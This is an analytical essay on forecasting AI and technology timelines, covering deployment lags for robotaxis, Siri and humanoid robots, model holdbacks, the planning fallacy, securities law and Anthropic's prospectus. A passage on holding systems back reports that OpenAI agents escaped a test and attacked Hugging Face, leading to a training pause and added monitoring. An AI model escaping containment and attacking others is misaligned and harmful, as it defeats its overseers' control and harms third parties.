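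Waymo's Californian cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and nearly half of the miles had no passenger, so a shortage of cars doesn't explain the slow summer. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, and Hubbard thinks this could have contributed, along with a fleet that grew faster than demand and preparation for new areas. A forecast that assumed rides would grow in step with the fleet would have been wrong, at least for that quarter. In August the state also approved a service area of 18 counties, up from five, but Waymo said it would expand into it gradually, so the approved map is a poor guide to where people can get a ride.

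### Siri and humanoid robots

Apple showed a more capable version of Siri, its voice assistant, in June 2024 and advertised it with the iPhone 16 that September. It postponed the features in March 2025 and withdrew the ads, as Tsai (2026) recounts in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*. The new assistant came out on 14 September 2026, according to Holt (2026) in *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate*, though Apple had not yet resolved its release in the EU and China.

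Apple released the Siri features 27 months after demonstrating them. It had originally said that features would arrive over the following year. If that meant by June 2025, Siri was 15 months late and took about 2.3 times as long as planned.

Little of that time was strictly deployment lag. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, later said that the first version had worked but not reliably enough, so the company rebuilt it. In January 2026, Apple announced that it would use Google's Gemini models. In June 2024, it had a demonstration that worked some of the time. An outsider who measured the delay from that date would have included the product's development as well as its release.

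Buyers sued Apple for false advertising over delayed Siri features, and in May 2026 it agreed to pay $250 million. A judge approved the settlement in July (Miller, 2026, *Apple Siri settlement*). Owners have until 21 December to claim up to $95 per device (AppleInsider, 2026, *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features*). Apple earned about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year, so the settlement cost it less than a day's profit. Companies rarely face a real penalty for missing a date, but this one is probably too small to make Apple much more careful about the next.

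The start of the delay is also hard to date for humanoid robots. Tesla announced Optimus in August 2021, and a prototype walked onto a stage in September 2022. In January 2024 Tesla released a video of Optimus folding a shirt, but viewers noticed a gloved hand at the edge of the picture, guiding it. People also controlled the robots remotely at a Tesla event that October. These demonstrations showed that the robot's body could make the movements, a much smaller achievement than deciding which ones to make.

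Musk's dates for Optimus have changed in much the same way as his dates for cars.

| Said | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Ready for production by 2023 | Missed by nearly three years |
| June 2024 | More than 1,000 working at Tesla in 2025 | About 150 shipped in 2025, by one estimate |
| January 2025 | Several thousand built in 2025 and doing useful work | The same 150 |
| April 2026 | Production from late July or August 2026 | Started by early December |

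The estimate of 150 comes from Omdia, a research firm, and is at least 85% below the number promised in June 2024. Musk told investors in January 2026 that Optimus was not yet doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories. In 2025, by Omdia's count, the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 4,000 humanoids, many of them for research, education or entertainment. Building thousands of humanoids was evidently possible, so Tesla's shortfall had more to do with the difficulty of making a robot useful, or with Tesla's own design, than with any general limit on production.

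Tesla designed the Fremont line to make a million robots a year, but output may not come near that capacity for years. As with Waymo's approved map, readers should wait for a count of what is in use.

### Holding a system back

Companies sometimes hold back a model they could release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, but held back the full version for almost nine months because it feared misuse. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after extensive safety testing.

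In 2026 such delays began to affect training as well. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused any development over safety. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that many Astra workloads would stay paused until they met stricter security rules. New monitoring also used about 20% as much computing power as the workloads it monitored.

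The August limits on Astra cut its computing use by 59%, but total use fell by only about 2% because other models took up most of what Astra lost. OpenAI reports that the other models' allocation rose by 17.2%. These figures imply that those models had been using almost three times as much as Astra before the cut. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats this as a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. The result is a fair warning to anyone who hopes such limits will slow AI in general, though OpenAI aimed these only at Astra and did reduce its use.

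Kahn reports that OpenAI began releasing Astra to the public in early September, about four weeks after imposing the limits. OpenAI had not published an earlier release date, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the wait was due to safety.

A forecaster can't assume that one company's delay will apply to another, because companies can respond differently to similar evidence. In mid-August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might end up on different release schedules.

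Governments can also delay a model's release or cause a released model to be withdrawn. OpenAI presented GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, while the US government was restricting access to it (Fortune, 2026). The model became generally available on 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but an export control order of 12 June led it to disable them for every user. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026).

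In *Scoop*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) writes that by November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. People at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

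This is weaker evidence about release dates than it may seem. The sources are anonymous, "many" could mean almost any share of the staff, and executives decide whether to release a model. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits first, which would make a release more likely if true. OpenAI had also just released a model that it rated a critical cybersecurity risk. But the company told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Forecasters should probably assign a substantial probability to the strongest models being used only internally, while still expecting most models to be released.

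Anthropic added that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face supports this, because the models responsible were unreleased. Anyone forecasting harm therefore can't assume the risk begins on the release date.

### A wait before the next model

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit meant to prevent AI from improving itself without people keeping up. The limit is one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and it would make a company wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh's *AI* (2026) gives the proposed legal wait as 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's voluntary wait as 14 days. The voluntary wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic has also put off the main training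 of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Such a wait can delay later capabilities as well as releases. Suppose a company needs four more generations of model to reach a milestone. At four months each, it would finish at the end of March 2028. If each of the first three has to wait before it can help with its successor, the company could reach the milestone later than that.

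| Wait per generation | Total waiting | Milestone moves to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | End of March 2028 |
| 14 days | 42 days | Mid-May 2028 |
| 60 days | 180 days | Late September 2028 |
| 90 days | 270 days | Late December 2028 |

These dates assume that all other work stops during each wait. Researchers could instead continue with the previous model, much as OpenAI's researchers moved their computing power away from Astra, so the true delay would be shorter unless testing found a problem. Still, a legally required wait of 90 days could plausibly delay a target like OpenAI's by several months, while 14 days would hardly matter. The breakthrough date and the lag in the deployment formula aren't separate inputs, because a lag before internal use delays every breakthrough that depends on that use.

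### Measured lags

| Case | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview, June 2026 | General release, July 2026 | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Already in training runs, July 2026 | Release began, September 2026 | At least 6 weeks |
| GPT-4 | Training finished, August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | 7 months |
| GPT-2 | Announced, February 2019 | Full version released, November 2019 | 9 months |
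| Siri | Demonstrated, June 2024 | Release, September 2026 | 27 months |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Driverless tests, late 2020 | Paid driverless rides, June 2022 | 18 months |
| Waymo, Phoenix | Regular driverless tests, October 2017 | Public driverless service, October 2020 | 36 months |
| Waymo, Phoenix | First driverless ride, October 2015 | Public driverless service, October 2020 | 60 months |
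| Optimus | Prototype walked, September 2022 | Not yet on general sale, December 2026 | At least 50 months |

The first four rows apply to general-purpose software that people use over the internet. Once such a model works, a company can offer it to millions of people within weeks, and a delay of more than nine months would be unusual. But the rows leave out any models that companies have kept back.

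Siri's delay is a poor guide to either kind of product because it is counted from a demonstration. It is more useful as a warning about delays to assistants that act on someone's private messages and apps, because a company needs that software to be right nearly every time.

The driving and robot rows apply to machines in the physical world. A reasonable starting estimate for a first public service is three to five years after a convincing driverless test or ride. Cruise took only 18 months, but its case ended badly. Growth to thousands of machines can take several more years. For a company's tenth city, Denver's one year is a better guide than Phoenix's five. The two Waymo rows for Phoenix differ by two years only because they start from different events, so a forecaster should choose the starting event before looking up the lag.

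### Separate questions for capability and release

Suppose a forecaster gives a company a 40% chance of having a new AI system by the end of 2027 and another 10% chance of getting it in the first quarter of 2028, for a total of 50% by 31 March. If the system arrives by the end of 2027, it has a 90% chance of being released by 31 March, and if it arrives in the first quarter of 2028, it has a 50% chance. The probability of release by 31 March is then 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.5, or 41%. If there is also a 30% chance that the company keeps the system for its own use, the probability of release falls to 0.41 × 0.7, or about 29%, while the probability that the system exists remains 50%. If the product were a robot or a car that took at least three years to go from breakthrough to release, a breakthrough in 2027 would leave practically no chance of release by March 2028.

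The more willing companies are to keep models for internal use, the less outsiders can infer from the absence of a release. If nothing has come out by 31 March and companies release whatever they can, the chance that the system nonetheless exists is 0.09 / 0.59, or 15%. With the 30% chance of internal-only use, it is 0.213 / 0.713, or 30%.

A forecaster can avoid confusing the two by asking:

1. By 31 March 2028, will the company have a system that meets the criterion, whether or not anyone outside can use it?
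2. By the same date, will any paying customer be able to use that system without special approval?

Checking when a company achieved a capability requires an evaluator with access to the company, while anyone can check when it was released. For an automated AI researcher, the date the capability is achieved matters more, since the company itself would be the first user. For a robotaxi, passengers and most investors care about the release date.

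In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem more than 150 years old. The proof was made with a research version of Claude that the company had not released. A forecasting question about whether AI could prove the hypothesis by the end of that month would have resolved "yes", even though the public could not yet use the model that proved it.

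## Why announced dates tend to be early, and which statements say more

AI has often moved faster than outsiders expected, but when companies have missed their own target dates, they have nearly always been late. Whoever announced the date may have been honestly optimistic or may have had something to gain from an early one. The press may also have repeated the boldest of many predicted dates.

These explanations imply different things about a company's private views. If the company is honestly optimistic, its internal documents should give the same date as its speeches, but if it chose the date for strategic reasons, the documents should give a later one. Selection can produce early dates even if nobody is biased.

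### Honest optimism

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term *planning fallacy* for people's habit of expecting a project to go to plan even though they know similar projects usually run late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports the classic experiments. In the first, 37 psychology students who were finishing honours theses predicted how long the work would take, and how long it would take if everything went as well, or as badly, as it possibly could.

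| | Average days | Share of students finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 30% |
| If everything went badly | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | |

The average thesis took 1.6 times as long as the student's best estimate. The median ratio for Musk's factory and product dates was similar, at 1.7. The students had no financial motive to underestimate, so a company can overrun by that much without being dishonest.

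Later experiments in the series looked for the cause. Students who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about the steps ahead and seldom about how earlier projects had gone. In another experiment, about 30% of students finished a computer exercise by the day they had predicted. The figure was only 38% in a second group, who were asked to recall similar assignments before predicting. A third group also had to describe how this assignment could turn out like the earlier ones, and 60% of them finished on time. Apparently people remember their delays but attribute each one to something they think won't happen again.

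In the last experiment, students overestimated how long *other* people would take. The experiment was small and about coursework, but its result resembles the record on AI benchmarks, where outside forecasters often expected slower progress than occurred. Insiders who predict dates that are too early and outsiders who predict dates that are too late can both be sincere.

The planning fallacy explains why a factory opens late better than it explains why a breakthrough hasn't happened. The students predicting when they would finish their theses could list most of the steps, and nobody doubted that the theses could be written. Tesla's promises of self-driving were still mostly unmet five years after their deadlines, a much longer delay than an overrun of 1.6 or 1.7 times would produce.

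Money can also distort an honest belief. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) found in *The Role of Motivated Reasoning in Optimistic Time Predictions* that taxpayers who expected a refund predicted earlier filing dates than other taxpayers did, though the refund had much less effect on when they actually filed. These taxpayers had nobody to deceive, so an early date that suits a company doesn't show that anyone there is lying.

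### Strategic dates

Software buyers in the 1980s called a product *vaporware* if a company announced it long before it existed and delivered it late or never. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, explains why a company might announce a product early. It models a market in which people want to own whatever most other people own. If a company announces a future product, some buyers wait for it, and the existing product loses users it needed. The announcement can therefore determine which product wins and can leave buyers as a group worse off.

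The data fit this story reasonably well. *Truth or Consequences* (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001) examined software announcements from 1985 to 1995 and found a pattern consistent with some companies deliberately using vaporware to keep competitors out. An earlier survey of managers, *New Product Preannouncing Behavior* (Eliashberg and Robertson, 1988), found that companies with a weaker market position were more likely to announce early, which makes sense because a challenger has few sales of its own to lose while customers wait. Both papers show that announcing early can benefit a company, but it is much harder to show that a particular company didn't believe its date.

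Earnings forecasts are easier to study than AI timelines because the result arrives within months, as a number. Rogers and Stocken (2005), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, found that American managers slanted their forecasts in their own favor mainly when investors would have had trouble detecting it. If that carries over to AI, long-range dates are especially likely to be slanted, because a target three years away for a milestone that nobody has defined is very hard to check. But Hribar and Yang (2016), in *CEO Overconfidence and Management Forecasting*, found that overconfident chief executives are also more likely to miss their own forecasts, so some of the errors are honest mistakes.

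Tesla's robotaxi promise of April 2019 shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. Ten days later, the company announced a $2.3 billion offering of shares and convertible notes. *Technopuff of Broken Promises*, a hostile timeline of Musk's claims by flyingpenguin, calls the prediction "the collateral". The timing does look convenient, but Musk kept promising full autonomy "this year" in 2022 and 2023, when Tesla wasn't selling new shares. An offering can't explain those dates, though a high share price helps a company in any year.

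### Selection

Suppose ten company heads each make an honest, unbiased estimate of when a milestone will arrive, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. The earliest of the ten estimates will be about 4.6 years too early on average. If journalists report only that one, the public will get a date that is likely years too early, even though none of the company heads was biased.

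Some evidence suggests that less accurate forecasters get more attention. Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from political experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) and found that the experts the media consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than the others. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that economists who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes had worse records overall, because someone who always predicts extremes will occasionally be right. A leader who became famous for one bold AI prediction that came true may deserve less trust on the next one than the fame suggests.

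Selection also affects who announces dates. People who expect powerful AI soon are presumably more likely to found or join an AI company than people who expect it in 2070. Selection affects the wording too, because hedges tend to disappear as others repeat a date, as happened when OpenAI's "goal" became something it "will have".

Selection can't fully explain the early dates, however, because the twelve self-driving predictions Musk made between 2015 and 2023 all came from one person and were all too early.

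### What insiders know

An obvious objection is that company leaders have seen results that nobody else has. This was a strong argument by late 2026, when the model that proved the Riemann hypothesis was unreleased and METR's evaluators had found that the evidence most useful for judging Anthropic's pace was largely private. Discounting every Anthropic statement by the same amount would also have been a mistake for its August risk report, which understated how fast the company's research was speeding up.

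Inside knowledge helps more with near dates than with distant ones. When Musk announced a limited release of Tesla's software eight days ahead, or Altman said that two models would probably be out within weeks, the software and models already existed and they knew it. But nobody has yet seen a result that settles whether AI will be able to do a three-month research project unaided in March 2028. Insiders have better trend data than outsiders, but they still have to extrapolate from it.

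A forecast's reliability also depends on which insiders make it. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a third company, where employees bet on outcomes such as sales and product launches. The market prices were more accurate than the companies' own expert forecasts, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower, though Google's market still leaned optimistic. So employees knew things that the official forecasters had missed or ignored, which is a reason to trust insiders as a group more than the date a company announces.

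### The tweet and the engineer

On an earnings call in January 2021, for example, Elon Musk said he was confident that Tesla's cars would drive themselves more reliably than a person that year. On 9 March, officials from California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, asked Tesla staff on a call about Musk's public claims. According to the DMV's memo of the call, Tesla's director of Autopilot software told them that "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality". The DMV tried to redact that sentence before releasing the memo, but according to flyingpenguin it was still there as white text on a white background.

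According to the same memo, a higher level of automation would require the driver to step in only once every one or two million miles, and Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement. A date reached this way depends heavily on the rate assumed. If drivers had to step in every ten miles, for example, and that distance grew tenfold each year, the software would reach a million miles in five years. If the distance only doubled each year, it would take almost seventeen. An engineer and a chief executive who disagree about the rate could therefore give dates more than a decade apart.

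The memo is a regulator's summary, so the famous sentence may not be the engineer's exact words. Tesla also had a reason to sound modest. California requires companies that test autonomous cars to get a permit and report how often their drivers take over, and Tesla avoided this by describing its software as driver assistance. In late 2020, its lawyers told the DMV that the software would "continue to be an SAE Level 2" feature, meaning one that needs a driver's constant attention. Only months earlier, Musk had predicted that the basic functionality for Level 5, full autonomy anywhere, would be ready within the year. Investors and regulators were hearing different things, each suited to the audience.

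In this case the regulator's version was much closer to the truth. But the memo doesn't prove that Musk was insincere, because he may have heard the engineers' view and disagreed.

### What American law allows

Whether Musk was sincere matters a great deal in court. Investors who sue for securities fraud must show that a statement was false or misleading when made, that it was important enough to affect investors, and that the speaker acted with intent or something close to it. For statements about the future, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 adds a *safe harbor*. A judge asks roughly these questions.

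1. Is the statement about the future? Plans, goals and projections count, and so do the assumptions behind them. "The production line is running" does not.
2. Did the company identify it as a forecast and name the important things that could go wrong? If so, the safe harbor protects it. The warnings have to be specific to the business, and an executive on an earnings call can refer listeners to a written list.
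3. If the warnings were inadequate, can the investors show that the speaker *actually knew* the forecast was false? If they can't, the safe harbor still applies.
4. Was the statement too vague for a sensible investor to rely on? Lawyers call this *puffery*, and nobody can sue over it.
5. Was it an opinion? Then the investors generally need to show that the speaker didn't hold it, that it contained a false fact, or that it left out something about its basis that made it misleading.

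A company needs only one of these defences to work. The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so the government can still bring a case.

*Wochos v. Tesla* shows how the safe harbor works. In 2017 Tesla told investors it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, a rate it first reached in the last week of June 2018. Investors argued that Musk knew the goal was unreasonable because people at the factory had told him so. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Tesla in January 2021, finding that the staff's doubts didn't show that Musk shared them. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021) explains that a goal accompanied by meaningful warnings stays protected even if it rests on assumptions based on present facts.

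The court treated "on track" in the same way, since anyone who announces a goal implies that it looks achievable. Legally, the phrase adds almost nothing to the goal, which is a concern for readers who take it as a report on progress.

A district judge also dismissed the self-driving suit, in September 2024. Thomas Lamontagne had filed it in February 2023, and two Michigan retirement funds later took over as lead plaintiffs. They argued that Tesla and Musk had misled investors about the technology between 2019 and 2023. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024), most of the statements were within the safe harbor, too general to sue over, or not false when Tesla made them.

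In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit agreed. It sorted the statements into three groups, about safety, capability and timelines, and found that the investors had not adequately alleged that any of them were false. The ruling, quoted at length in *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal*, treated some of the statements about when cars would be autonomous as opinions. For the rest, the investors relied partly on Tesla's dealings with the DMV, but the judges said that documents from late 2020 and March 2021 couldn't show that earlier statements had been false. They added that Tesla never told the regulator that the timeline was impossible, and had confirmed that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". Mealey's reported in January 2026 that the panel had refused to rehear the case (*9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*).

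The phrase that explains why Musk's dates were unreliable also helped to defend them, because a court has to decide whether a speaker lied, and an honest extrapolation is not a lie. The memo came too late for the investors' case, but it was excellent evidence for a forecaster, who wants to know whether a prediction will come true.

Statements about the present are legally riskier than predictions. In August 2018 Musk tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The US securities regulator sued, and Musk and Tesla paid $20 million each to settle. His prediction of a million robotaxis "next year" had far more effect on what people thought Tesla was worth, but it carried less legal risk because it was about the future.

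### Why a first share sale is different

The 1995 law's safe harbor doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. It also applies only to companies that already file regular public reports, which newcomers usually don't. The usual justification is that investors have no record of earlier forecasts and results to judge a new company by, and that its owners have an unusually strong reason to talk up the price.

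The rules on IPO documents are also stricter. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an IPO can recover losses from a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to mislead. Judges still give some weight to specific warnings, under an older doctrine called "bespeaks caution", and an honest opinion isn't false merely because it turns out wrong. But a company that put "we expect powerful AI in early 2027" in its prospectus would take a legal risk that it doesn't take in a blog post.

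### Anthropic's prospectus as a forecast

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is therefore useful to compare with other statements by the company's leaders. In the table, the passages on cures come from the copy in Turner (2026), *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, and the November wording comes from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

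| Subject | The filing | Anthropic's leaders elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeding up AI research | "We may imminently meet" the company's own threshold (added 2 November) | Clark: 60%+ by the end of 2028 for AI able to build its successor |
| Medicine | AI will speed up biology, "potentially curing diseases" such as cancer and Alzheimer's | Amodei, 2024: 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, once powerful AI exists |
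| Catastrophe | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Amodei: a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity |

The ideas are much the same in both columns, but the filing gives no years or percentages. Given the legal rules, one would expect this whether or not Amodei still believed in the dates, so a reader shouldn't take the omission as a sign that he has changed his mind.

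Anthropic's essays aren't always bolder, either. Its June 2026 essay on AI that builds itself includes a timeline whose last stage, "Closing the loop", is dated "20XX?". In that stage, agents can build and train models themselves. Only weeks earlier, Clark had estimated a 60% chance of something very similar by the end of 2028, but in a personal newsletter, whereas Anthropic published the essay as a company.

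*Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) summarises a passage in the November amendment to the filing in which Anthropic says it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude build new frontier models *safely* without meaningful human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. This is compatible with Clark's 60%, which is about ability alone, but it suggests that forecasts of what Anthropic will do should use a lower number.

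Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the company's IPO filing "unusually candid". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played down the danger of AI "quite a lot" and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Both are probably right, because Mills was comparing the filing with other companies' prospectuses, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic's own people say.

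The length and drama of the warnings in Anthropic's S-1 don't show how likely the company thinks the risks are, and the word "could" in a risk factor gives no probability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. A company gains legal protection from every risk it lists and loses little by listing an improbable one, so companies tend to warn too much in risk factors, just as they tend to promise too much in speeches.

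The changes between versions are more informative. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, reproduces the October warning that Anthropic "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterwards. In the November amendment, Anthropic admitted that it had already missed one. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) translates the new passage into Chinese and notes that a sceptic could read it as advertising, since a prospectus is also a sales document. Another possible explanation is legal. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened, so lawyers who knew that ruling would have wanted the past event in the document.

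"Imminently" was also accurate, since Anthropic declared eight days later that it had met the threshold. This is a weak test of the company's foresight, because the predicted event was its own declaration. But it fits the pattern that insiders' statements are most reliable about the next few weeks.

### What a mistake costs the speaker

A statement is more informative when the speaker would lose something by being wrong. The table is ordered roughly by how much the speaker would lose, from least to most.

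| Kind of statement | What a wrong date costs | What it reveals about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Some embarrassment | Little |
| Blog post or essay | The same, but the wording is on record | Slightly more, especially if it defines the milestone |
| Pay package | A bonus that the executive never receives | The longest period the parties thought worth allowing |
| Regular securities filing | Little, if the warnings are adequate | Little, since the warnings usually swamp the date |
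| IPO prospectus | Possible damages without proof of intent | A lot, but dates are rare |
| Contract with milestone payments | The sum in the contract | The most, if the sum is large |
| Purchases of chips and power | Billions of dollars over many years | Mainly a belief in demand |

Pay packages are weaker evidence about timelines than they seem. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an award for Musk worth up to about $1 trillion in shares. One of its milestones is a million robotaxis in commercial operation within ten years, the same number he had promised for 2020. If he fails, he gives up nothing he already owns, so accepting the deal doesn't show that he thinks the milestone is likely. The ten years are still informative, because when the board had to set a period with money attached, it chose one much longer than Musk gives in interviews.

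Contracts can be the best evidence about a date, because the parties have to agree on a specific date and a price. Helion's agreement with Microsoft includes penalties if the fusion plant is late, though their size isn't public. Such contracts are uncommon in AI, and companies sometimes remove the relevant terms. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI and Microsoft stopped tying OpenAI's revenue-share payments to AGI.

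Spending on chips and power is at the bottom of the table because mistakes there cost the most. By 2 November, Anthropic had signed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, "substantially all" of it for computing and infrastructure. Many people treat such sums as proof that a company believes its timeline.

Spending a lot on chips doesn't by itself show that a company believes its announced date. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained that a signal separates two types of people only if it is easier, or more worthwhile, for one type than for the other. Buying chips would reveal a belief in the date if only a company that held the belief would buy them. But a company that expects AGI in 2040 will also buy chips if its customers want more of today's models than it can supply.

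Anthropic was in roughly that position. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, twelve times what it had been a year earlier. It also used $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which cost much more than comparable capacity under its long contracts, and Mills notes that the company admitted in the filing that it had underestimated its needs before. Rijo describes the $895 billion as spread over the next two decades. Even payments would come to about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The payments are probably not even, and the company has other costs. Still, an executive who expected some further growth in sales but no breakthrough could have signed for a large part of the total.

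The likelihood ratio makes the comparison clearer. Say a reader gives a company's 2028 date a 30% chance. A company on course to meet the date might place big chip orders 95% of the time, and a company that was going to miss it but had plenty of customers might do so 85% of the time. Seeing the orders raises the probability only to 32%. Now suppose that the company instead signs a contract with a heavy penalty for missing 2028, and that a company on course would do this 40% of the time and the other kind 10% of the time. The probability rises to 63%, even if the penalty is a tiny fraction of the cost of the chips. (All these inputs are invented, but the gap between the two results doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.)

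We can learn more about a date from spending that would be wasted if the milestone came five years late. Most data centres would not be wasted, because the company could rent them out or use them to serve ordinary customers. Tesla took more of a risk when it decided to end production of two car models and give their factory space to Optimus, because it gave up existing sales for a product that didn't yet do useful work. Those two models sold in small numbers, though, so Tesla gave up fairly little revenue.

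Spending can also be lower than a leader's stated beliefs would suggest. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that if Anthropic bought all the computing that its fastest growth path would justify, being wrong by even a year could bankrupt it, so the company bought less. A company's spending therefore reflects how large a forecasting error it can survive, as well as the date it thinks most likely.

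## Correcting and scoring company forecasts

A reader who knows that company dates tend to be early still has to work out how much to correct one. Daniel Kahneman, one of the psychologists who identified the planning fallacy, met this problem while helping a team in Israel write a new high-school curriculum. The team's members guessed that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. Then one of them asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

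### Reference class forecasting

The expert's second answer ignored the team's plans and relied on the results of similar projects. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells the story and turns the approach into a three-step method.

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, large enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Find out how those projects ended, and work out how often each outcome occurred.
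3. Place the new project in that distribution.

In Flyvbjerg's data on transport projects, rail cost an average of 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. Cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. If poor data had caused the errors, the forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low.

A planner corrects a new forecast by adding a percentage, called an uplift, that depends on how much risk of an overrun the investors will accept. For a British rail project, *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives an uplift of 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 68% for a nine in ten chance. If the promoters estimate £4 billion, the budget should be £5.6 billion for the even chance or about £6.7 billion for the nine in ten chance.

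The method also applies to completion times. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, calculated uplifts for both time and cost. They tested the cost uplifts by leaving out one road project at a time, calculating the uplift from the others, and checking whether it would have covered the omitted project's overrun. The uplift meant to be enough half the time was enough for 9 of 18 projects, and the one meant to be enough 80% of the time was enough for 14 (78%).

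A forecaster may want to adjust a corrected forecast because the project looks better than others in its class. Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn that this adjustment can bring back the original bias, so it needs strong evidence. But corrections can also be too large. In 2012, a British transport official told them that the uplifts added to estimates had come to exceed the overruns.

The method is weakest for projects like an automated AI researcher. Flyvbjerg concedes that it can miss outcomes with no precedent and that a good reference class is hard to find for an unfamiliar technology. Software also has a history of extreme overruns. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found that IT cost overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which a few enormous cases can dominate the average. For such projects, a range of uplifts is safer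 than a single one.

### How past technology forecasts turned out

Several reviews have checked old technology forecasts against what happened. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, graded 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. A forecast was a hit if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 about 2000 was a hit if the event came between 1997 and 2003, and a miss if it came earlier or later. By this rule, 35% were hits, compared with 21% for random guesses.

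An earlier study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), used the same rule on forecasts with shorter horizons as well. Of the nine forecast features it tested, only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. The underlying project checked 1,055 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

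Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much more encouraging result. They collected 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.76. Not every scientist scored every forecast.

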